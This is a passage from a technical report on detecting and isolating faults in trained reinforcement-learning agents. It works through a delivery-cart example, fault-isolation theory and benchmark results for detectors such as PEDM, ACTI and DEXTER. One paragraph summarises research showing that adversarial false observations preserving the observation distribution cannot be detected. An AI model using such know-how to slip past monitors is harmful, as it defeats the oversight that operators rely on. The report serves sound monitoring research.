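| Ensemble disagreement | Can see, if the models disagree about the false state | Only through later consequences: the score never uses the observed next state | Cannot see: states and actions stay the same | Can see, if the models disagree about the new readings | Only through later consequences: the agents must reach unfamiliar states |
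| State-action occupancy | Can see, if the reading or its pairing with an action is unusual | Only through later consequences: the agent must reach unusual pairs | Cannot see: the pairs stay the same | Can see, if the object produces unusual pairs | Only through later consequences: the encounter must lead to unusual pairs |
| Reward residuals | Only through later consequences: the agent must act on the false reading and earn an unexpected reward | Only through later consequences: the reward model must err on unfamiliar transitions | Can see: the same transition earns a different reward | Only through later consequences: the object must lead to transitions the reward model predicts badly | Only through later consequences: the encounter must lead to transitions the reward model predicts badly |
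| Models of other agents' actions | Can see, if the fault distorts the record of the other agent | Only through later consequences: the other agent must respond to the change | Cannot see: the first agent's reward doesn't affect the other agent | Only through later consequences: the other agent must respond to the object | Can see: the other agent takes actions the model considers unlikely |

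## Whether a sensor fault, an actuator fault and changed dynamics can be told apart

A transition detector can register both a corrupted sensor and changed dynamics, so a technician can't tell from its alarm which one to look for. Control engineers treat fault detection and fault isolation as separate tasks. In *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), a study of a turbocharged engine, detection means determining whether a fault is present, and isolation means locating its root cause.

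A high detection score is little evidence that a detector can tell faults apart. The prediction-error detector of Haider and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.96 when they severely disturbed the dynamics of a pole-balancing task, and the same score when a sensor was badly calibrated in another version of the task. Broad labels don't separate causes either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists blurred cameras, a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and unexpectedly heavy rain all as causes of "covariate shift".

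### Two faults with the same readings

Suppose the delivery cart's counter starts to read 1.5 times the true position. Or suppose the counter is accurate but a mechanic has fitted the wrong gear, so the motor turns the wheel 1.5 times as far and the cart moves 1.5 metres per "forward" command. The table is for a cart that unloads once the counter reads 10 or more, and it omits the door, the second cart and the occasional motor failure.

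| "Forward" commands so far | Faulty counter: reading (true position) | Wrong gear: reading (true position) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 1 | 1.5 (1) | 1.5 (1.5) |
| 2 | 3.0 (2) | 3.0 (3.0) |
| 6 | 9.0 (6) | 9.0 (9.0) |
| 7 | 10.5 (7) | 10.0 (10.0, against the end wall) |

For the first six commands, both faults produce the same readings and the proximity sensor registers a clear path, so the frozen policy acts the same in both cases. A transition detector that predicts a reading of 1 after the first command receives 1.5 and raises an alarm in both cases. But no detector can tell the two faults apart at this stage, because their records are identical.

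The two carts can be told apart after the seventh command. The cart with the wrong gear runs into the end wall, where its accurate counter reads 10. The other cart has only reached metre 7, but its counter reads 10.5, which is impossible for an accurate counter in a corridor 10 metres long. If a technician drove this cart on to the wall, its counter would read 15. A shut door at metre 3 would have revealed the difference sooner, because both carts would stop there, with the faulty counter reading 4.5 and the accurate one 3.

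These tests work because someone knows where the wall and the door are without relying on the counter. The depot wall wouldn't help, because the faulty counter reads correctly there (1.5 times 0 is 0). The frozen policy doesn't seek out useful landmarks, and with the faulty counter the cart unloads at metre 7 and turns back before it reaches the end wall.

The reading at the end wall can show whether the counter is at fault, but it can't distinguish the wrong gear, which is an actuator fault, from a smooth floor, which is a change in the surroundings. If the floor were so smooth that the cart rolled on for another half metre after each command, an accurate counter would read 0, 1.5 and 3.0, and then 10 at the wall, as it would with the wrong gear.

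### Relabelling the states

The cart's two faults are an example of a general problem. Suppose a sensor fault turns each state s into a false reading f(s), and no two states share a reading. Now imagine another world with accurate sensors, in which the true state u moves exactly as the false readings did:

p̃(u′ | u, a) = p(f⁻¹(u′) | f⁻¹(u), a)

Here f⁻¹ converts a false reading back into the original state. If the starting states are relabelled in the same way, the first reading has the same probability in both worlds. Given the same reading, the policy chooses each action with the same probability, and by the formula the next reading also has the same probability. Repeating this step shows that the two worlds produce the same distribution of complete records. Any detector that sees only observations and actions therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling the worlds apart. This holds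 for every policy that acts on the record alone, so even a carefully planned test drive wouldn't help.

For the faulty counter, f(s) = 1.5s. The step from metre 6 to metre 7 becomes a step from 9 to 10.5, with the same probability of 0.98. To match the faulty counter's readings along the whole corridor, the other world would need a corridor 15 metres long, with the door at metre 6. A wrong gear can't lengthen a corridor, so the position of the end wall shows whether the counter or the gear is at fault. The record is enough to tell the two faults apart only when combined with such outside knowledge.

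If two explanations predict the same record with the same probability, the record doesn't change their relative odds. If counters fail ten times as often as mechanics fit the wrong gear, a faulty counter is still ten times as likely as a wrong gear after the readings of 0, 1.5 and 3.0. A technician could reasonably check the counter first because of the failure rates, but not because of the readings.

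Faults that lose information can cause similar confusion. A counter stuck at 6 and a motor that failed at metre 6 both produce readings of 6, 6, 6. The two faults produce identical readings until the cart with the stuck counter, which is still moving, reaches something its proximity sensor can register.

### Changes that hide each other

Two simultaneous changes can also leave the distribution of observations unchanged. In an example by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70% of runs, and its camera works. Later it starts on the left in 30% of runs, and the camera mirrors the image, so each side looks like the other. The agent still observes "left" in 70% of runs, but now only when it is on the right.

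A detector that scores only the first image can't register a mirrored camera or reversed steering. Once the agent moves, the mirroring can become detectable, because a step to the right looks like a step to the left. If the steering were also reversed, the movement would look normal, and only something asymmetric in view, such as lettering on a wall, could reveal the mirrored image.

A wheel with 1.5 times the original circumference would have a similar effect on the cart. The cart would move 1.5 metres per command, but a wheel-turn counter would still rise by only 1. The readings would be 0, 1, 2 and so on, as in training, until the cart reached the end wall at a reading of about 6.7.

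Wibowo and colleagues leave to future work the question of when interaction data are enough to identify the source of a change. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an attacker's false observations leave the distribution of everything the agent observes and does unchanged, no test of those observations and actions can detect the attack better than random guessing, even though the true states differ.

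### Where actuator faults belong

Researchers disagree about how to classify actuator faults. Wibowo and colleagues, in their five-component taxonomy, count noise added to a robot's commands as a change in transition dynamics, because they take a in p(s′ | s, a) to be the action before the noise is added. But they call a the "executed action" when they introduce their factors. If a is the action after the noise is added, the noise would change p(a | s, o), the factor they assign to policy implementation.

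Haider and colleagues also class altered commands as changed dynamics because, they argue, actions influence how the system behaves. In their tests, they multiply each command by a constant, add a constant to it, or add random noise.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, give actions a separate class. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues also list actuator faults separately from dynamics scaling, but the two categories overlap. Dynamics scaling multiplies each change of state by 1 + 1.5σ, where σ is the severity, and they say it can represent altered mass, friction or actuator gain. At a severity of one third, the factor is 1.5, the same as for the cart's wrong gear. An actuator that pushes too hard can therefore count as changed dynamics, even though one that sticks counts as an actuator fault.

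The physics is the same in all of these schemes. They differ in whether the "action" is the command or what the machine carries out. If c is the commanded action and e the executed one, and e depends only on c, then:

p(s′ | s, c) = Σₑ p(e | c) p(s′ | s, e)

An actuator fault changes p(e | c), and a new floor changes p(s′ | s, e). With a record that contains only commands, we can detect a change in the left side of the equation, but we can't always tell which factor on the right caused it.

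Suppose a loose cable turns 49 in 100 "forward" commands into "wait". On the old floor, the remaining 51 succeed with probability 0.98, so the cart moves after about half of its "forward" commands. It also moves about half the time on the carpet with a working cable. Whether the two cases can be told apart from the record depends on which actions it contains.

| Actions in the record | Loose cable | Carpet |
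|---|---|---|
| Commanded only | "Forward" moves the cart half the time | "Forward" moves the cart half the time |
| Executed only | "Forward" works 98 times in 100, but "wait" often appears where the policy would choose "forward" | "Forward" moves the cart half the time |
| Both | Command and execution differ for 49 in 100 "forward" commands | Command and execution always agree |

The loose cable could look like a change in the policy if only the executed actions are available. This fits the reading that would place Wibowo and colleagues' noise under policy implementation.

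OOD-RL-Bench puts actuator faults in a separate class based on what the testers did. Its detectors receive the commands but no measurement of how the actuators responded, so they would have to infer an actuator fault from the lander's movements. A separate class is still better for repairs, because a technician needs to know whether to open the motor housing or inspect the floor. But a monitoring system can't reliably assign that class without an independent measurement of what the motor did.

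### Whether a delay fits the observation function

Gu and colleagues give time delays as one reason observations may be inaccurate, but their formal observation-disruptor takes only the current state as input, as does the observation function p(o | s). A counter that lags by one step usually reads 5 when a loaded cart is at metre 6, but it reads 6 if the cart's last "forward" command failed. The state is the same in both cases, but the observation depends on what happened one step earlier.

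Averaged over these possibilities, the counter at metre 6 reads 5 with probability 0.98 and 6 with probability 0.02, but these probabilities depend on how the cart drives. If a new policy sent loaded carts back from the bay, the counter could also read 7 at metre 6, even with the same lag.

A delay counts as a change in the observation function only if the state is redefined to include the past, as with the door's timer. If the state contains both the current and the previous position, the observation function can report the previous one. The longest delay in OOD-RL-Bench is 10 steps, so the enlarged state would have to contain the current state and the 10 before it.

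An observation delay can also look exactly like an actuator delay. Suppose an agent normally observes the whole state. If its observations start to arrive one step late, or its motor starts to respond one step late, the next observation depends on the current observation and the previous command. The probability of the next observation is p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ₋₁) in both cases, so the records look the same apart from the first step. Time stamps from the sensor, or a separate measurement of the motor, could distinguish the two delays.

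Mittag and colleagues make the delayed recordings in OOD-RL-Bench by inserting old observations once the flight is over, so the recorded commands still respond to the current state. A program with access to the policy could detect that the commands don't fit the recorded observations. A real delay would not produce this mismatch, because the policy would have acted on the old observations.

### How control engineers isolate faults

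Control engineers add independent checks on the same quantity. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* distinguishes two methods. Hardware redundancy takes a vote among several identical sensors. Analytical redundancy replaces the additional sensors with a model of the system, which saves weight and cost.

The model predicts a measurement ŷ, and the difference from the actual measurement y is the residual:

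r = y − ŷ

*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains that a residual is ideally zero when nothing is wrong. Sensor noise and model errors keep it from being zero, so engineers use statistical tests to decide when it has changed significantly. The prediction error of a transition detector is a residual of this kind.

One residual is enough to detect many faults, but telling them apart requires several residuals that respond to different faults. Suppose the cart gets a second counter on a free-running wheel, and a sensor on the drive shaft that measures how far the motor drives the cart before it coasts. In the table, 1 means that two quantities disagree and 0 means that they agree.

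| Comparison | First counter faulty | Second counter faulty | Wrong gear | Smooth floor | Shaft sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First counter and predicted position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second counter and predicted position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First and second counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaft sensor and command | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is the signature of a fault. According to *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), a fault can be isolated unambiguously only if its column differs from all the others. All five columns are different, so the checks can isolate any single fault in the table. Without the shaft sensor, the wrong gear and the smooth floor would have the same column. The original cart has only the comparison in the first row, which gives a 1 for the faulty counter, the wrong gear and the smooth floor alike.

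Simultaneous faults are harder to tell apart. If both counters fail in different ways, the first three comparisons show a disagreement and the last does not, but a faulty first counter on a smooth floor can produce the same pattern. Redundant sensors can also share an error. If the software multiplied both counters' readings by 1.5, they would agree with each other but not with the prediction, as they would on a smooth floor.

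Additional sensors can fail too. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) examines the machinery that sets the angle of a wind turbine's blades. Friction faults in its three cylinders lie in a part of the model with no redundancy. An additional sensor would make these faults detectable, but engineers still couldn't distinguish them from faults in the new sensor. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020), a review, describes methods for finding the smallest number of additional sensors needed and the variables they should measure.

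Whether two faults can be told apart may also depend on the state of the system. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) treats each fault's effects on the outputs over a short period as a set of directions. If, at a given state, the directions for one fault overlap with those for the others, no fixed linear combination of the outputs can perfectly isolate that fault. Similarly, the cart's faulty counter and wrong gear cannot be told apart in the middle of the corridor but can be at the end wall.

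### Diagnosis for deep reinforcement learning

These methods usually start from a model written by engineers. Developers often use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, because they have no reliable model or because the model is too complex to analyse. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, propose diagnosing such systems with a simulator. Their method estimates how likely the policy and simulator together are to produce a given series of observations, and treats the system as faulty if the estimate is at or below a threshold.

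A diagnosis is an assumption, consistent with the observations, about which components are faulty. A weak fault model describes only how each component should behave, so the diagnosing program can flag the "forward" action as abnormal but can't describe the fault. A strong fault model also includes precise descriptions of possible faults, such as "forward covers 1.5 metres". The weak model may be enough for replacing a part quickly, while the strong one also helps developers compensate for the fault or train a new policy.

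Natan and colleagues also describe how randomness, intermittent faults and missing observations make diagnosis harder. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, one unexpected next state is enough to link the fault to the action before it. If either is random, the program has to consider several possible actions or outcomes. If the fault is intermittent, the program also has to work out at which steps it occurred. When observations are missing, several diagnoses often fit. The cart's loose cable is hard to diagnose because it fails only sometimes and the motor also fails occasionally in normal operation.

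The paper defines the problem and provides test data, but does not offer a method that solves it. The data cover seven simulated environments, including CartPole, two Atari games and a taxi task. There are three faults for CartPole and ten for each of the other environments, and the probability that a fault occurs at each step varies. Every fault replaces the action chosen by the policy with another action, or sometimes leaves it unchanged, and none corrupts a sensor.

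The proposal shares this limitation. Its components are actions, and Natan and colleagues treat observations that are impossible under the policy and the simulator as evidence that at least one action has failed. In the example of the cart with the faulty counter, they would diagnose a fault in "forward" because of the recorded 1.5 metres, although the motor is working. The consistency-based approach could avoid this mistake if the list of components also included the counter. For the readings 0, 1.5 and 3.0, it would then return both the counter and the motor as possibly faulty, and a reading of 15 at the end wall would show that the motor could not be the only faulty component.

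## Measured detection of sensor, actuator and dynamics faults

A detector can register only what its inputs reveal, and experiments with injected faults show how close real detectors come to that limit. In OOD-RL-Bench, which covers the widest range of faults so far, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine anomalies in the lunar lander simulation. The lander's record has eight numbers per step: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of turn, and two for whether each leg touches the ground.

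### Nine anomalies for one lander

A single frozen policy flew 20 runs with each anomaly. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. Mittag and colleagues added the first five anomalies in the table to recordings of clean flights and the last four to the running simulation. The table defines each anomaly and lists the detector with the highest average AUROC. The severity σ ranges from 0 to 1.

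| Anomaly | Change after onset | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random noise in every reading, σ times as large as the reading's normal variation | Window features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Each reading becomes zero with probability 0.8σ | Window features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Some readings keep their values but in a shuffled order | Window features | 0.999 |
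| Regime switch | All readings shift by 2σ standard deviations and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive up to 10 steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | The engines repeat one held action, more often as σ rises | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state is 1 + 1.5σ times as large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | The same factor grows from 1 to its full size over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
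| Dynamics altered under one action | The same factor applies only when the policy commands the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 |

The scores depend heavily on severity. For dynamics scaling, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 to 0.927 at 0.8. Different anomalies may not be equally strong at the same severity, so the table doesn't show which are harder to detect in general.

Most of the results can be explained by what each detector takes as input. Noise, dropout and shuffling disrupt how readings follow one another, which window features measure. A regime switch makes single readings unusual, so a marginal-state detector is enough to detect it. PEDM, which compares the next state with a prediction, did best on all three changes to the dynamics.

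Kernel density could detect the stuck actuator, although it scores single observations and has no access to the commands, because the stuck engine soon carried the lander into unusual states. The AUROC covers all 334 steps after onset, so these later states count heavily. Mittag and colleagues caution that the score doesn't mean a density detector can identify an actuator as the cause.

PEDM scores modestly on delayed observations because it can detect the delay only at steps where the recorded command differs from the one that produced the transition. Two neighbouring observations in a delayed recording are still a real pair from the clean flight, but the command recorded with them comes from a later moment. If the policy commanded "main engine" both then and at the earlier moment when the transition occurred, the recorded transition is normal.

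The score of 0.636 for dynamics altered under one action partly reflects how the benchmark labels the steps. Every step after onset counts as anomalous, even though the altered rule applies only when the policy commands the main engine. Suppose a detector ranked every altered step above all normal ones, while the remaining steps looked normal. If the altered steps made up a fraction q of the total, then:

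AUROC = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + q/2

With q = 0.27, this perfect one-step detector would score about 0.64. Mittag and colleagues don't report how often the main engine fired, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to PEDM itself.

### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Many earlier studies compared a detector's scores after the anomaly began with its scores earlier in the same run. This can give a detector a high AUROC even when the anomaly has no effect. For example, suppose a detector always scores about 1 while the lander is descending and about 2 once it nears the ground. Later steps will then score higher than earlier ones on every flight, with or without a fault.

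Mittag and colleagues avoid this with matched-time comparison. They fly a clean run from the same random seed as the anomalous run and compare the two step by step. For example, they compare the score at step 300 of the anomalous run with scores from the same stage of clean flight. Any trend that occurs on every flight then affects both runs equally.

The correction had its largest effect on a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which finds a stretch of normal flight similar to the current one and measures how fast the two move apart. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two thirds of clean flights as anomalous, this detector separated the falsely labelled part from the rest with an AUROC of 0.812. Its average AUROC over the nine real anomalies fell from 0.901 with the older method to 0.539 with matched times. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

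The older method can also make a detector look worse than it is. On the falsely labelled clean flights, kernel density had an AUROC of 0.376, because its scores tended to fall as a flight went on.

A faulty run and its matching clean run can be in different situations at the same time step. After a live fault, for example, the faulty lander may still be hovering at step 300 when the clean one has landed. The comparison therefore includes the fault's consequences as well as the fault. It is only possible in testing, because a deployed agent has no matching clean run.

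### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its average delay was 272 steps out of a maximum of 334, the value Mittag and colleagues assign when a detector raises no alarm. With dynamics altered under one action, its average delay was the full 334 steps.

Many anomalous steps scored higher than their clean counterparts, which improved PEDM's AUROC, but PEDM still missed them because they fell below its threshold. That threshold equals the highest score on a reserved set of clean steps, so one clean step that was exceptionally hard to predict, such as a rough landing, could set it for every later flight.

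| Anomaly | Detector with the best AUROC: delay in steps | Fastest detector: delay in steps (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density: 45 | Mahalanobis distance: 32 (0.889) |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM: 297 | Window features: 27 (0.899) |
| Gradual drift | PEDM: 326 | Window features: 81 (0.799) |
| Observation delay | PEDM: 323 | Window features: 73 (0.533) |
| Dynamics altered under one action | PEDM: 334 | Cumulative sum: 146 (0.470) |

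For dynamics scaling, an operator would probably prefer window features, which ranked the steps almost as well as PEDM and raised the alarm 270 steps sooner. In the last two rows, however, the fastest detectors could barely separate anomalous steps from clean ones, so many of their alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after onset.

A detector with a high AUROC can also have a high false alarm rate. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.919 on the stuck actuator, but a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous steps would also flag 51% of the clean steps.

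### Six environments, with ten policies in each

OOD-RL-Bench used only one policy in one environment. Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments in their follow-up study, which introduced the ACTI detector. They kept the lander and added Acrobot (a jointed arm that has to swing upwards), three simulated robots that run or walk, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and fitted the detectors separately for each policy, which shows whether a result depends on one particular policy.

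They also checked the anomalies before running any detector. To pass, an anomaly had to change the record more at stronger settings than at weaker ones and produce at least five distinct levels of effect. Of the 54 combinations of environment and anomaly, 39 passed. Only sensor noise, sensor dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator passed in all six environments.

The others failed for several reasons. Dynamics scaling and gradual drift made the simulations of all three robots numerically unstable. In four environments, a longer observation delay sometimes changed the record less than a shorter one. For instance, a running robot repeats its stride, so readings delayed by about one full stride could closely match the current ones. The fault that altered the dynamics under one action failed in four environments, either because the chosen action was too rare or too common or because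 there were too few levels of effect.

Mittag and colleagues originally required six anomalies per environment. They lowered the number to four after seeing which ones passed, but before testing any detectors. Selecting anomalies this way prevented them from choosing severities that favoured their own detector, but it also removed the lander's two hardest anomalies from the main comparison. Three of the four that remained were sensor faults added to recordings.

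On those four anomalies, ACTI had the highest average AUROC at 0.958. Among the established detectors, PEDM came next at 0.917, followed by a simpler detector that predicts the next state with a single model (0.911) and DEXTER (0.905). Mahalanobis distance reached 0.827 and kernel density 0.715. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest anomalies, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

PEDM's average delay in this study was only 12.5 steps, close to ACTI's 11.1. Both the anomalies and the threshold were different, however. Mittag and colleagues now set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, which flags about 1 clean step in 20. Delays of 11 or 12 steps are therefore less impressive than they look, because a detector whose scores were independent from step to step and unaffected by the anomaly would still raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average.

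### What the commands and the backward model added

To measure how much the commands helped, Mittag and colleagues removed them from both of ACTI's models. The average AUROC fell by only 0.010, and alarms came about 6 steps later. The commands probably helped so little because the policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, apart from a little random exploration. Commands might help more when a policy chooses more randomly, but Mittag and colleagues didn't test such a policy.

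An earlier pilot with one policy put the benefit at 0.09, nine times as much, but it compared steps before and after onset within the same run. In the full study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, could separate falsely labelled steps on clean runs, which shows how easily comparing steps within a run inflates a score.

ACTI's backward model brought no measurable benefit. Without it, alarms came 2.2 steps sooner, and a related ranking measure that gives more weight to precision improved by 0.004. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that calibrating the scores for each time step may already have removed part of the ordinary prediction difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel.

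At the middle severity, averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 compared with scoring single steps, while calibration for each time step added 0.009. ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scored each step by itself, was 0.041. PEDM might close much of the gap with the same averaging, although the study has no direct test of this.

Calibration for each time step also requires runs with a clear beginning. A lander's tenth step is comparable from one flight to the next. A delivery cart that runs for months without a reset has no such comparable step, so its developers would need to calibrate against something else, such as its position on the route.

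### Results by mechanism

Mittag and colleagues separately report the anomalies that passed in only some environments. The lander results closely follow the detectors' inputs. The table gives the AUROC averaged over ten policies and five severity levels.

| Detector | Correlation break | Dynamics scaling | Gradual drift | Observation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.504 |
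| Ensemble disagreement | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.518 |
| Window features | 0.940 | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.514 |
| DEXTER | 0.886 | 0.737 | 0.679 | 0.508 |
| ACTI without commands | 0.955 | 0.803 | 0.720 | 0.517 |
| ACTI | 0.956 | 0.805 | 0.724 | about 0.68 |
| PEDM | 0.932 | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

The last column is the clearest test of the earlier argument about delays. If each pair of delayed observations is genuine and only the command beside it is wrong, a detector that isn't given the commands should do no better than chance. ACTI scored 0.517 without commands and about 0.68 with them. The average benefit of 0.010 is a poor guide to this fault, which wasn't among the four in the main comparison.

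Ensemble disagreement scored close to chance on dynamics scaling, as expected, because it never uses the observed next state. More surprisingly, the cumulative sum scored 0.501 on the lander, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit gradual drift in OOD-RL-Bench. In this study, it added up deviations in the readings themselves, so it missed the same kinds of fault as the marginal-state detectors. Summing prediction errors would have tested accumulation more fairly.

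The detectors ranked differently in Breakout, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.835 on dynamics scaling and PEDM scored 0.727. This is probably because of how the testers created the anomaly. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that their dynamics faults in Breakout feed altered observations back into the loop, while those for the robots change the simulated physics. The observations in Breakout could therefore become unusual themselves, much as they would with a faulty sensor.

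Commands also helped less with delays in Breakout. PEDM scored 0.540, while ACTI scored 0.680 with commands and 0.662 without them. The player's commands only move the paddle, so a wrong command has little effect on the predicted picture. ACTI's lead over PEDM without commands must come from something else, perhaps its averaging or calibration, but the study doesn't separate their effects in this case.

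Using commands didn't help ACTI detect dynamics altered under one action on Breakout, although this anomaly should have been the best case for them. ACTI scored 0.894 with commands and 0.897 without, compared with PEDM's 0.600. Averaging can explain part of ACTI's lead, because it spreads evidence from an altered step to its unaltered neighbours, which a one-step detector can't do. But averaging wasn't enough on Acrobot, where no detector scored above 0.65 on this anomaly.

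### Noise that changes only in its pattern over time

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues had already found a serious weakness in one-step prediction. They tested PEDM on pure noise whose values began to depend on those one or two steps earlier, and it detected the change no better than chance. They also added this kind of noise to control tasks, including CartPole and Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target.

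Aljaafari and colleagues later ran DEEDEE on the same tests. It scores windows the same way as DEXTER but uses 2 features instead of 794. The table gives the range of AUROCs for the three detectors across noise levels or fault types.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, correlated noise in the observations | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Reacher, same, one-step correlation | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.82–0.87 |
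| Reacher, same, two-step correlation | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.77–0.80 |
| CartPole, correlated noise in the state | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Reacher, correlated noise in the state | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Reacher, minor action faults | 0.59–0.62 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Reacher, severe action faults | 0.95–0.99 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |

PEDM's results with noisy observations in Reacher closely match what its input can reveal, since a single transition can show a one-step correlation but not a two-step one. The sequential version of PEDM showed the same difference, raising its alarm after about 20 steps with one-step correlation but taking nearly the whole run with two-step correlation.

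PEDM detected severe action faults, which alter the agent's commands, far better than the window detectors did, as expected from its input. In CartPole, PEDM scored between 0.94 and 1.0 on these faults, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of detector.

Oddly, DEXTER did worse on severe action faults than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that the detector needs time to fill its window. This explanation is plausible for CartPole, where a severe fault can quickly drop the pole and end the run, but less so for Reacher, where runs normally have a fixed length.

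Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps from before and after a fault began in the same run, which may partly explain DEXTER's results. DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor faults in their tests, which also included changes in body mass and added forces. A trend that occurs in every run could produce such similar scores for different faults. This remains uncertain, because DEXTER didn't show such a trend in later checks by Mittag and colleagues, which used other environments.

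Nasvytis and colleagues also report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. Results of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 would average 0.50, but this rule changes the 0.45 to 0.55 and raises the average to 0.53. PEDM's averages of 0.59 for noisy observations and 0.57 for noisy states may therefore be even closer to chance than they appear.

### Why two features can be enough

DEEDEE's features are the mean of the window and a measure of how close the latest value is to the others. Neither was designed to measure correlation over time, and Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why the features detect it so well.

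The mean alone can explain much of it. If each noise value has a variance of 1, the mean of ten independent values has a variance of 0.10, because high and low values largely cancel out. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, which fades with distance as in the tests, the variance of the mean rises to about 0.85. With a two-step correlation of the same strength, it is about 0.46. The mean therefore lands far from its usual value much more often, although single readings are no more extreme. A version of DEEDEE that used only the mean scored between 0.80 and 0.87 on CartPole with noisy observations.

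DEEDEE also trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE's reported advantage should be treated with some caution because one of its settings has to be tuned on separate validation runs. The DEEDEE paper's scores for DEXTER on altered body mass in Reacher (0.85 and 0.88) also differ from those of Nasvytis and colleagues (0.71 and 0.73), even though both papers used the same implementation and their other DEXTER scores for Reacher agree.

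### What the tests left out

All of these measurements come from simulators, mostly with small state vectors. The lander has 8 readings and the largest robot 45. Breakout is the only game with images, and a fixed random projection reduces each set of four frames to 128 numbers before any detector receives it. The results may not carry over to an agent that works from full camera images.

Most of the sensor results in the two studies by Mittag and colleagues also come from faults added to stored runs, so the policy never acted on the faulty readings. This could make the scores too low, because a misled policy might have taken the agent into unusual states, or too high, because the mismatch between commands and readings gives the detectors extra evidence. Nasvytis and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise during the run.

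None of the four studies measured how well its detectors respond to a new object or to another agent that behaves differently. Only the ACTI study tested changed rewards, in a side check which confirmed that detectors without access to rewards don't react to such changes.

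## Changed rewards

Researchers disagree about whether a change in rewards is an anomaly once the agent has stopped learning. A carpet or a faulty counter affects how the trained cart moves, but a change in the reward for its deliveries may not affect its behaviour.

### Whether a changed reward counts as an anomaly

Anomaly classifications with one class for each component of the decision process include a class for rewards. Wibowo and colleagues count it as a shift when the same transition starts to earn a different reward, whether or not the agent reacts.

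*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys deliberate attacks on agents and ways to train agents to withstand them. It covers only perturbed observations and altered dynamics. Its formal model includes a reward function, which the policy learns to maximise, but the policy chooses actions from observations alone, and the description of a single step leaves out the reward. Once trained, such a policy no longer uses rewards, so changing them can't affect its actions.

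Müller and colleagues leave rewards out of the sensory and semantic classes too, because rewards can take a lot of resources to compute in deployment.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a survey of attacks covers what can disrupt an agent's behaviour, while a component scheme classifies what has changed. An operator needs the wider view, because a cart that takes every parcel to a closed bay is failing at its job even if it drives perfectly. This report therefore counts a changed reward as an anomaly, although it often needs no detector. The dispatcher who moves the bay, for example, can tell the technician. Detection matters more when rewards change without anyone deciding it, as when the reward subtracts the cost of electricity and the price rises.

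### A frozen policy after the bay moves

Suppose the dispatcher moves the delivery bay from metre 10 to metre 7. The frozen policy doesn't receive rewards as input, so the cart still unloads at metre 10, and every detector that uses only the cart's readings and commands has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Ignoring the door and motor failures, a round trip takes 22 steps, so a cart that takes 10,000 steps a day would make about 450 worthless deliveries in that time.

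This argument assumes that nothing else changes. If people stop collecting parcels at the old bay, the parcels may pile up until they block the cart. A marginal-state detector could then detect an obstacle that was absent in training, but it would be reacting to the pile, not to the changed reward.

Fixed parameters are not enough for the argument either, because an agent can still adapt through its memory of recent rewards. Such an agent might stop unloading at metre 10 after a few unrewarded deliveries, and the change would then be visible in its commands.

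### Logged, delayed and noisy rewards

Suppose a scanner checks each parcel and a computer logs the reward. If the log is never wrong, the reward residual at the first unrewarded delivery is enough to show that something has changed.

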